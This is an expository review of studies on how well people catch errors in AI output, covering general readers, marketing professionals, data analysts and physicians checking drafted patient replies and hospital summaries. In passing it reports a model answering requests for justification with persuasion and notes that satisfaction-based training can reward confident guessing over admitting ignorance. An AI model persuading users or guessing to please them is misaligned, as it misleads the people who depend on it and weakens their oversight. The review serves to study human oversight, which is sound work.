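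Running the search themselves did not significantly change how well participants detected errors. This isn't surprising, because they left 97% of the queries unchanged and mostly saw the same pages as the group with fixed results. The experiment tested the effect of clicking a button to search, so it is weak evidence about people's skill in searching. Participants also didn't always follow the instructions, and only 67% of their screenshots were usable. The main analysis included everyone, so it may understate the benefit of actually searching.

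Running the search raised the ratings of correct answers from 3.98 to 4.16, but fixed results did not. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may distrust an AI system when it supplies evidence for its own answer. They checked whether one group had received better search results and found no significant difference.

Participants in both search groups still rated answers with minor errors above the midpoint of the scale on average, even though about 91% of the sets of search results contained at least one correct answer to the question. They may not have read the results closely, or the results may have answered the question without covering the detail that the model had changed. Some participants may also have noticed the wrong detail and still given a 3 or a 4 because the rest of the answer was right.

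The results might also have been worse for less familiar questions. Many websites correct popular myths about Napoleon or sugar and children, but few discuss a particular patient's medical notes or a company's sales last quarter. About half of the search results contained an AI-generated response, so some participants may have been checking one AI answer against another.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". People who scored higher gave lower ratings to major false answers (p = .016), but their ratings of minor false answers were not significantly lower (p = .802). They were also more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer. Thinking hard helps when an answer conflicts with something the reader knows, but without that knowledge it may only make the reader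 more confident.

Participants in the two search groups gave the AI system overall ratings of 3.34 and 3.33 out of 5, compared with 3.55 in the control group. A company that makes its model's mistakes easier to find may therefore get lower ratings for the same model.

### The cues people say they use

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how they decide whether to check an answer with a search outside an experiment. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations. Of those, 58% said they had recognized them by the poor quality of the content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers, and another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

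Survey wording greatly affects these percentages. In the 2024 experiment, participants chose their reasons from a list, and 58% selected a lack of common sense, 58% logical errors, and 71% unverifiable claims. People may often use common sense but rarely think to mention it unless the survey lists it.

To use any of these cues, readers compare the answer with itself or with what they expect. Anyone who has seen a painting of Napoleon would immediately find it absurd that he was more than seven feet tall. The version that made him two and a half inches shorter contains no contradiction and nothing absurd, so a reader can reject it only by knowing roughly how tall he was. It also fits the popular belief that he was very short, so many readers will find it more plausible than the true answer, and relying on intuition will make them worse at this question.

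The wording of an answer can also reveal a gross error. Asked what colour the sun is from space, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave neon green as its major false answer, described as "a closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide". A reader who knew nothing about the sun might reject this because it sounds like a conspiracy theory. The minor version gave pale violet and then discussed the Earth's atmosphere, much as the correct answer did. Readers lose this cue when a model uses the same calm tone for true and false statements.

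People can't describe hallucinations they didn't notice, so their reports about the cues they use don't show how many errors those cues miss. In the survey, 14% of respondents were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as a quick filter when checking isn't feasible, though they warn that it can create unwarranted confidence. The recommendation seems reasonable for answers that feel wrong, but the feeling that an answer is right is much weaker evidence.

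Relying on intuition is even riskier when people also use it to decide what to check. In the survey, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone who follows this rule will check the claim about a neon-green sun, which they would have rejected anyway, but not the more plausible claim about Napoleon's height.

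These figures probably overstate how much people check. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also said they relied uncritically on AI-generated summaries. Another, who mentioned having had many texts summarized, lost trust after seeing the survey's example of a hallucination. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. By contrast, Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Both findings can be true, because people who check some of the time rely on unchecked output the rest of the time.

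Respondents to the American survey disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred advice to check the results. That fits the experiments, in which search results helped more than a warning, although people liking a message is not evidence that it works.

### False answers from newer models

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's latest experiment, which used more capable models. In October 2025, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write correct and false answers to 36 TruthfulQA questions. In February 2026, 599 American participants each saw 18 responses. In four of the five participant groups, the system sometimes refused to answer.

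Participants rated correct answers about 0.82 points higher for accuracy than false ones on the five-point scale, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent, even when much better models wrote the false answers. This gap falls between the control group's gaps in *Catch Me if You Search* for minor errors (0.32) and major ones (0.97). But the experiment had only one level of falsehood, so this comparison doesn't show whether errors are becoming harder to detect. To find out, researchers would have to show the same participants equally serious errors from old and new models.

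People who disliked uncertainty were worse at this task. The researchers measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". The gap was 0.93 points for people one standard deviation below the average on this scale and 0.72 for people one standard deviation above.

Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. Average satisfaction with unexplained refusals was about 1.2 out of 5. Brief explanations raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when refusals were more frequent. As with choices between two texts, developers who train a model on users' satisfaction may therefore reward the wrong thing, in this case guessing when the model doesn't know.

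All three experiments have limits that would remain with newer models. The researchers asked models to write the errors, and those models could also write the correct answers. A model's unprompted errors are more likely to concern things it doesn't know, including the obscure topics that the researchers left out. General readers would probably also know less about those topics and miss more errors. However, misconceptions are unusually hard to detect in one respect, because readers may already believe the false answer. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the detection rates could be higher or lower than in everyday use.

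The rates vary with the material. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-imaging study, 27 participants recognized hallucinated content with an average accuracy of 84%. Accuracy was similar for errors about relations, entities and attributes, at 86% to 91%. These rates are far above the 25% to 57% in the 2024 experiment, but the participants in the 2026 study were in a laboratory and had a different task.

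### From a low rating to a decision

In everyday use, readers have to decide whether to act on an answer, look for another source or stop using the system. A low rating does not measure that decision. Experiments that measured such decisions found that doubts about an answer do not always affect them.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants first dealt with an assistant that argued for false claims and others with one that argued for true claims. The false claims persuaded people less often, so participants had some ability to resist them. But without being told whether the assistant had been right, those given the false assistant were as likely to trust it in the final trial as the others were to trust the truthful one. The paper proposes that people were sure enough to keep their own opinion, but not sure enough to conclude that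 the assistant was unreliable. People may therefore need feedback from a source they trust before they become more careful with a system that has misled them.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined whether people reached the right answer when they could check a chatbot's answers by searching. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, which looks like a difference in response bias. People who were more familiar with chatbots also did worse when the chatbot was wrong, but digital literacy helped people find the correct answer in those cases.

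## Marketing and sales professionals checking AI data analyses

In a 2025 survey, researchers asked marketing and sales professionals to find the mistakes in AI-generated analyses of marketing data. Unlike the general readers who judged claims about Napoleon or the sun, these participants were domain experts in the business questions. They were not programmers, though, so they were also non-specialist users.

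The AI had written code to analyse the data, and participants read a plain-language explanation of that code. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes, asked them directly to identify any, and offered them money for doing so. Participants still frequently missed flaws serious enough to lead to a bad business decision. Spotting many of these flaws required only knowledge of marketing, or no special knowledge.

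### An accurate explanation of a bad analysis

A reader can check a summary by comparing it with its source. This doesn't work for an explanation of code. The explanation can describe the code accurately even when the code answers the wrong question, so the reader has to judge the decisions behind the analysis.

Take an invented example. An online shop wants to know where to spend next year's advertising budget, and the AI explains its answer like this:

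> I used the December sales records and replaced missing values with zero. I then divided each channel's sales by the amount spent on it. Email returned $30 per dollar, search advertising $4 and television $2, so I recommend moving the whole budget to email.

Anyone can see that December shopping doesn't represent the whole year. A marketer would also know that the shop's emails go mainly to existing customers, so spending ten times as much on them won't bring in ten times the sales. Replacing missing values with zero is a more technical flaw. It would make television look worse than it was if the television figures arrived late.

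The explanation openly mentions the December records and the zeros, but as if they were routine procedure. To object, a reader has to stop at one of these phrases and think of what the AI could have done instead. The survey's researchers think participants struggled at this step to apply their expertise, or ordinary critical thinking, in an unfamiliar technical setting.

The survey setting could have made participants seem better or worse at catching errors than they are at work. They got more warnings than most employees do and had a reason to look for mistakes. But they had no real budget at stake, and the researchers note that people might catch more errors in their usual surroundings or in their own area of marketing.

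At work, these professionals could also question the AI, although this may not help much. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, it often responded with persuasion.

### Breaking the answer into steps

To find out why participants missed so much, the researchers rewrote the AI's responses for a second, smaller survey. They split each analysis into separate steps, clarified the jargon and listed alternative approaches for each decision. In the invented example, dividing sales by spending might be its own step, and the alternative listed might be to estimate what one more dollar would earn in each channel.

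The changes helped, and participants who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. But these flaws were not directly related to the alternatives, which were often too technical for participants to evaluate. The researchers suggest that the alternatives prompted people to engage more deeply with the analysis. Perhaps seeing other options shows readers that a step was a choice, so they look at it again.

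Participants often still struggled to reason through the steps. Some recognized that an alternative was better than what the AI had done and others didn't, and neither professional experience nor time on the task explained the difference. When people vary this much, a small group can do well just because it includes two or three good checkers. The rise could also partly reflect a change in response bias. The researchers call the result early evidence.

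Other teams have divided AI analyses into steps, mostly to give users more control. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) compared three designs in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. The first solved the whole task at once and then took follow-up requests. The second showed the AI's assumptions and code at each step and let users edit the assumptions before continuing. The third let users edit all the assumptions together, then the plan, then the code. Users felt more in control with the step-by-step designs, but people can feel in control of an analysis and still miss its errors.

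Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested PISTA, an AI agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes the data or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user sees the formula and an explanation, and can correct the step before the agent continues. Sixteen people tried both PISTA and an equally capable agent without these features. The researchers report that participants caught errors with PISTA that they would have missed when reviewing a finished spreadsheet.

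Before building PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues tested a simpler version on eight people. The participants found the steps easier to check, although steps that were too small became tedious and steps that combined too many operations were hard to check. They were often unsure what to question, and all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes". Six were computer scientists or electrical engineers, so this difficulty isn't confined to marketers.

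Many of the marketing and sales professionals preferred graphs and concrete results to descriptions of statistical methods. *ColDeco*, a tool for inspecting AI-written spreadsheet code, splits a solution into helper columns so that non-programmers can see concrete intermediate values. But graphs can mislead. *VArify* (2026), which presents a system for checking AI answers in food science, cites research in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking visualizations.

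### How trained analysts checked AI analyses

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which participants had more training and could also examine the data. The 22 participants were Microsoft employees with experience in data analysis. Only two had the job title of data scientist or data analyst, and ten were program managers. Thirteen described themselves as no more than somewhat comfortable with programming.

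The analysts imagined that an intern had given a dataset and a question to an AI assistant and wasn't sure about the answer. They could read the AI's explanation and code, and sort and filter the original data, the intermediate tables and the result. The experimenters started with a practice task that contained an error, so the analysts knew what to expect, and answered questions about the data and the goal.

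The mistakes were real ones made by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, the leading tool of its kind in 2023. The researchers started with 660 questions written by data scientists, took 50 that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and found that Code Interpreter also got 22 of those wrong. They used eight wrong analyses and two correct ones. The analysts made 52 checks in total, 39 of them on wrong analyses.

Gu and colleagues did not report a detection rate, but they listed the stages of every check, including whether the analyst noticed a possible problem. The table below counts these cases.

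| Mistake in the analysis | Analysts who noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|
| Left "Nivea Men" out of a ranking of Nivea products | 4 of 4 |
| Ignored correct television frequencies in other columns | 4 of 4 |
| Misread a "2021" column as each hotel's rank in 2021 | 5 of 6 |
| Kept bad budget figures in a ranking of films by return on investment | 4 of 5 |
| Filtered in the wrong order and counted bookings as flights | 4 of 5 |
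| Compared the cheapest fares at each time of day, not the average fares | 3 of 6 |
| Counted returned units, not distinct products | 2 of 4 |
| Calculated percentages in the wrong direction | 2 of 5 |
| None (two correct analyses) | 6 of 13 |

Analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of wrong analyses (72%) and 6 of the 13 checks of correct ones (46%). If a noticed problem counts as a flag, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.67. Even if every check is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.5. This includes zero, so the analysts may have had no ability to tell wrong analyses from correct ones. The count is also generous, because an analyst could notice something other than the real mistake, or notice the mistake and then decide it was fine.

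The analysts did best when the data contained something that didn't fit. Anyone who scrolled through the products could see "Nivea Men" and wonder why it was missing from the ranking. Two analysts raised objections that required no programming. One checked the flight analysis because 2,800 flights a day "felt like a lot", and the other questioned the film ranking because it included *Jurassic World*, which is not a Bollywood movie.

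The professionals noticed a problem in 7 of 15 checks on the last three mistakes in the table, compared with 21 of 24 on the other five. In those three cases, the AI had given a tidy answer to a slightly different question from the one asked. The groups are small, and the pattern only appeared after the results were counted.

One of these mistakes would matter to any sales manager. The intern had asked how many items bought in November were later returned, to find out how many different products might have quality problems, but the AI added up the units. If customers returned three faulty kettles and two faulty lamps, the AI would answer five, when only two products had problems. To notice this, a reader needs to remember the purpose of the question and see that the AI added up quantities.

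Two of the four analysts who checked this answer noticed nothing wrong. One of them reviewed the original data carefully, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be, and approved the answer when the result matched. Because he relied on the AI's interpretation of the question, his check could only confirm that the result followed from the method.

A sensible check can miss an error in much the same way. The AI was supposed to break down television shows by genre and language. One analyst said he would feel confident "just at a glance" if the percentages added up to 100. They added up to 100 across languages when they should have done so across genres, and he did not notice. However, the intern's question can also be read as asking for what the AI calculated, so it is debatable whether the AI made an error.

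Programming skill made little difference to how often analysts noticed problems. Those who were very comfortable with code noticed a possible problem in 14 of 18 checks of wrong analyses, and the others in 14 of 21. Several who didn't know Python translated the steps into a language they did know, such as the database language SQL. Gu and colleagues conclude that it matters more to understand common data operations, such as filtering, merging and averaging. If so, marketers could learn much of what they need without learning to program.

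The two groups checked different analyses with different materials, so the results don't show that analysts are better than marketers at finding errors. The analysts also had plenty of time, about 17 minutes per check on average. They usually began with the AI's method (41 of 52 checks) and often turned to the data after noticing a problem, which people who have only a description of the method can't do.

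### Why people miss flaws they could recognize

The simplest explanation for the marketers' results is that they trusted the AI too much, but the survey's researchers reject this because they had warned participants, asked them to find mistakes and paid them for doing so. Still, people can find an AI's explanation convincing even if they believe that the AI is often wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI whether or not it was right. General readers also missed many false answers despite being warned.

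A second possibility is that careful checking was too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. In two of its experiments, with 340 and 286 participants, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for accuracy.

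A simple formula shows how this works. Let p be the chance that an analysis contains a serious flaw, H the reader's hit rate, L the loss from acting on the flaw and C the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × H × L > C

Suppose one analysis in five is seriously flawed, acting on a flawed one costs the company $2,000, and checking an analysis takes two hours of work at $60 an hour. A marketer who would find half the flaws saves an average of $200 per check, which is more than the $120 the check costs. One who would find only a fifth of them saves $80, so the check loses money. A marketer who expects to find nothing therefore has good reason to skim, so a lack of effort can result from a lack of skill.

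The survey supports this explanation only in part. Some responses suggested that participants weren't interested enough to work through the AI's approach. But time spent on the task did not predict who recognized the better alternatives, which it should have done if effort alone were the problem. (People who are lost may also take longer, so this evidence is not decisive.)

Unfamiliarity with the choices in an analysis explains the results better. It accounts for why people could miss flaws that took no technical knowledge to spot, and why they found more when the page presented each decision as one option among several. It also accounts for the limited improvement, since a reader who doesn't understand an alternative can't judge whether it is better. The evidence would be stronger if the second survey had been larger.

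Omissions probably add to the difficulty, as they do in summaries. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, analysts noticed a possible problem in all eight checks of the analyses that left out "Nivea Men" or the correct television frequencies. They could see the missing items in the tables. But a marketer reading that the AI had "selected all Nivea products" would have to remember that the men's range has a separate name.

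Better displays might therefore help more than better explanations, but experts need the right display, which can take a lot of work to get. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. The biologists used Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own data, and all ten looked at images to check its work. They knew their specimens well and could judge, for example, whether the AI's outlines followed the visible cells.

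The AI produced 75 visualizations over the ten sessions, none of them interactive. Four of the biologists left the tool 17 times in total to inspect images in napari, a viewer they already knew. One biologist got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. The researchers had no list of the AI's errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many the biologists caught. It does show the biologists using their knowledge once they had the evidence in a familiar form, which the marketers lacked.

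Fewer people will check an analysis when a plausible answer is already on the screen. Spivak and Tory (2025), in *Fiction vs Friction*, argue that the effort of checking may determine whether users check AI-made charts at all. Checking gets harder as AI agents carry out longer tasks, because the user sees the finished result but not the decisions behind it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), most participants wanted to do other things while an agent worked and review the result afterwards. People and agents together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including 10 of 12 on one task.

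## Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages and hospital summaries

Physicians who check AI-drafted text have an advantage over the marketers because they routinely write the same kind of text. They can usually consult the source too, either a patient's message or the notes from a hospital stay. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages. The AI drafts a reply, and the physician can send it, edit it or start again.

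### Four faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues simulated this task in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary-care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether each physician corrected the errors before "sending" the replies.

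One draft misspelled the name of a medicine. Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, which is a factual error. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The last two errors are mainly omissions. The advice about stomach viruses could be accurate and still be dangerous, because it didn't tell the family to get urgent care.

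At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the range as 13 to 15. Only five flagged the draft about the child. One physician corrected all four drafts, so the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it. (PcMED Project gives the average share missed as 66.6%, which doesn't quite fit. Fifteen misses on one draft and at least 13 on each of the others make at least 54 out of 80, or 67.5%.)

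Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without edits, while 13 to 15 missed the error. So between four and eight physicians per draft edited it but left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that someone checked it properly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Those clinicians clearly weren't sending everything unread, but their edits don't show how many errors they removed.

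The simulation gives a hit rate of 25% to 35% but no false-alarm rate, so we don't know how well the physicians could tell faulty drafts from correct ones. Because it included only four faulty drafts, the hit rate for errors in general could be quite different. Some physicians may have noticed the misspelled medicine and left it, but it is hard to imagine anyone knowingly leaving the error about the child.

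Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Kahl and colleagues, by contrast, considered missing information harder to detect than hallucinations. Both omissions in the simulation involved medical emergencies, which physicians train to recognize from a short description. Physicians have far fewer cues when a detail is missing from a long record.

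In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. At least 14 of the 20 physicians both considered the drafts safe and sent a message containing an error, since 15 considered them safe and 19 sent such a message. The favorable ratings had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But physicians can correctly judge that most drafts are fine without being able to tell which ones contain errors.

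### Why physicians let errors through

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, distinguishes several habits that could explain such results. *Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less closely because it is usually right. *Automation bias*, the medical name for overreliance, means trusting the system too much, especially under time pressure. Readers may also have trouble thinking beyond the first plausible answer (functional fixedness) or check a draft less critically when it matches what they already suspected (confirmation bias).

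Biro and colleagues suspected complacency, because most of the drafts were sound. The draft's plausible diagnosis could explain the child's case just as well, since a physician who reads "stomach virus" next to a description of a sick child may stop considering other causes. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how many physicians would have missed the diabetes when writing the reply themselves, because all the messages came with AI drafts.

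Whether physicians see an AI draft before or after forming their own judgment probably matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it first. An inbox that opens with a finished draft always shows physicians the AI's version before they have formed their own judgment.

Experience helps physicians catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

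| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were nearly equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an average over all the mammograms would hide most of the benefit of experience. Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages don't apply to messages or summaries, because the radiologists were rating images, not checking text, and the researchers invented the suggestions.

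### Hospital summaries with two readers

Checking a hospital summary takes much longer than checking a reply to a patient, because the summary condenses notes from several days while the reply answers one short message. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested such summaries at NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York. The study used 100 general-medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. For each admission, the patient's own clinicians had already written a "hospital course", the part of the discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. A tool inside the hospital's record system, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote a second one.

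Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) then edited both versions without being told who had written which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each version. They aimed to make each summary complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation, which here means hallucinations and other wrong entries.

| Average change by residents | AI draft | Clinicians' version |
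|---|---|---|
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

The researchers calculated the first row by counting the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the original into the edited text, then dividing by the length of the longer version. This measures how much text changed, so it is a poor measure of safety. Changing "started" to "stopped" takes three characters, or about 0.15% of a 2,000-character summary, and could prevent a serious medication error. Deleting two wordy sentences might count for a hundred times as much. A language model measured the change in meaning by comparing the two texts as a whole, and a single wrong word might barely affect that score either.

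Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for hospital patients, then compared the edited versions. Each spent ten minutes reading each patient's record and judged 25 pairs, so each of the 100 pairs was judged twice. They rated the AI-drafted versions as clearly more complete. When they judged which version had less confabulation, they preferred the clinicians' version in 52 of 200 evaluations and the AI-drafted version in 19, and saw no difference in 129. In 43 of the 52, they considered the clinicians' version only slightly better.

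Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes the AI summaries as containing more errors, but the attending physicians judged only which of two texts was freer of errors, without counting them. A preference for the clinicians' version could reflect one wrong date in the AI summary or five, and "no difference" could mean that both texts were free of errors or that both were equally bad. The physicians also often disagreed. Two readers of the same pair gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on which of the four qualities they were rating.

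Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians under time pressure to make more documentation errors. The result is consistent with that, but nobody rated the drafts before editing, so the AI versions may have started with more errors and the residents may have removed the same share from both kinds of draft. Because models at the time could take in only a limited amount of text, the tool summarized summaries of the notes, which often put events in the wrong order. The residents left some of these mistakes in, though the researchers acknowledge that three minutes may have been too short to do better.

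On the second reading, the attending physicians found a problem that the residents' editing figures did not show. By those figures alone, the AI drafts would have looked better in every respect, since they needed fewer changes. The attending physicians could also compare two accounts of the same stay, which a second reader usually cannot do. If the accounts gave different dates for an operation, at least one had to be wrong.

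A second reader adds most when the two readers miss different things. If each catches one error in three, roughly as the physicians did in the message simulation, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 56%

of the errors, so 44% still reach the patient's file. Two doctors with the same training and the same three minutes probably miss many of the same errors, so they would catch fewer.

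A language model could serve as the second reader, but Fox and colleagues found that such models detect added or altered facts much more reliably than omissions. They removed, added or altered single facts in clinical notes and asked models to score each note against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, the models scored the faulty note below the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

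### Links to the original notes

After the pilot, NYU Langone had the tool link each fact in a summary to the clinical note it came from, which makes checking sources much quicker. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a pilot with heart-failure records, physicians who relied on source-linked summaries tended to review charts faster, with no loss of accuracy. But the links cover only facts in the summary, so a doctor who checks every link will not learn about an allergy the summary left out.

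Links can also make a wrong statement seem more credible. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

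With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 of these cases (92%) when they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one source supported it.

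These numbers are small, and the physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive. Those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, so their change of mind may partly explain the apparent support, rather than result from it. Still, these physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, were looking directly at the evidence, and had been told to judge it separately from the answer. They gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers, so forming a judgment first is sensible but does not reliably prevent physicians from abandoning a correct answer.

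### Wrong advice and worse diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Such training should help if physicians miss errors because they don't know how language models fail.

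Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses the physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

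| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The average probably understates how much a wrong recommendation lowered scores. If the scores weight all six cases equally and the three sound recommendations did no harm, the whole adjusted loss comes from the other three cases, at about 28 points each. The average also includes physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did.

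The trial measured how bad advice affects physicians' reasoning, not how well they check summaries. Their task was to solve the case, so a physician who noticed that ChatGPT was wrong would still lose points for not finding the right diagnosis. Missing the error wouldn't lower the score of a physician who had reached the right answer without reading ChatGPT's advice. The 14 points therefore can't be converted into a rate at which physicians detected errors.

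The study also had no comparison group of physicians working without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. It had no untrained group either, so it can't show whether the course helped. It does show that partly wrong advice can still do considerable harm after physicians have had 20 hours of training, including practice in critical evaluation. Physicians in a hospital that relies on a short online module are unlikely to be better protected.

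*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested whether showing physicians accuracy information alongside AI advice would reduce the problem. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious planted errors in three. This time both groups got the faulty advice, but one group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The group that saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

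Unlike a general warning, the traffic light changes from case to case, so it can direct attention to the advice that needs it. But the physicians got both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light may also have performed better in the trial than it would in practice, because the researchers had planted the errors and three independent models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. A mistake that all current models make would get a green light, and physicians who had learned to trust the light might then check less.

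### When physicians rate summaries as harmless

Physicians reviewing summaries of their own patients have reported much better results than these experiments. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care. A system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a hospital course every night for the patients of 11 attending physicians, who used the drafts in 57% of discharges. In safety feedback on 100 unedited drafts, they rated about 88% as having no potential for harm and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later concluded that it posed no risk.

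An attending physician who has seen the patient that morning and knows the plan can notice a missing diagnosis without searching the notes. The physicians in the message simulation had never met their patients. The Stanford physicians were also answering direct questions about errors, which presumably made them look harder.

In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, clinicians reviewed health summaries based on data from wearable devices and laboratory results. They judged 83% to have no or minimal potential for harm, 15% mild and 2% moderate to severe. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 20 physicians gave 200 evaluations of AI-simplified reports. They considered 10.5% of the reports potentially misleading and found none that named the wrong breast or category of suspicion.

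These ratings are open to the same objection as Kahl and colleagues' counts, since they reflect only the errors that physicians noticed. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F show how much this could matter. If T is the true share of harmful summaries, physicians will rate as harmful a share of

R = H × T + F × (1 − T)

and so

T = (R − F) / (H − F)

The Stanford physicians reported about 12% of the drafts as harmful. If they noticed only a third of the harmful drafts and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 36%. If they noticed a third but also flagged 5% of the harmless drafts, it would be 25%. If they noticed 80% and flagged the same 5% of harmless drafts, it would be 9%, below the reported share. All three are possible, because the pilot didn't measure how many harmful drafts the physicians missed or how many harmless ones they flagged.

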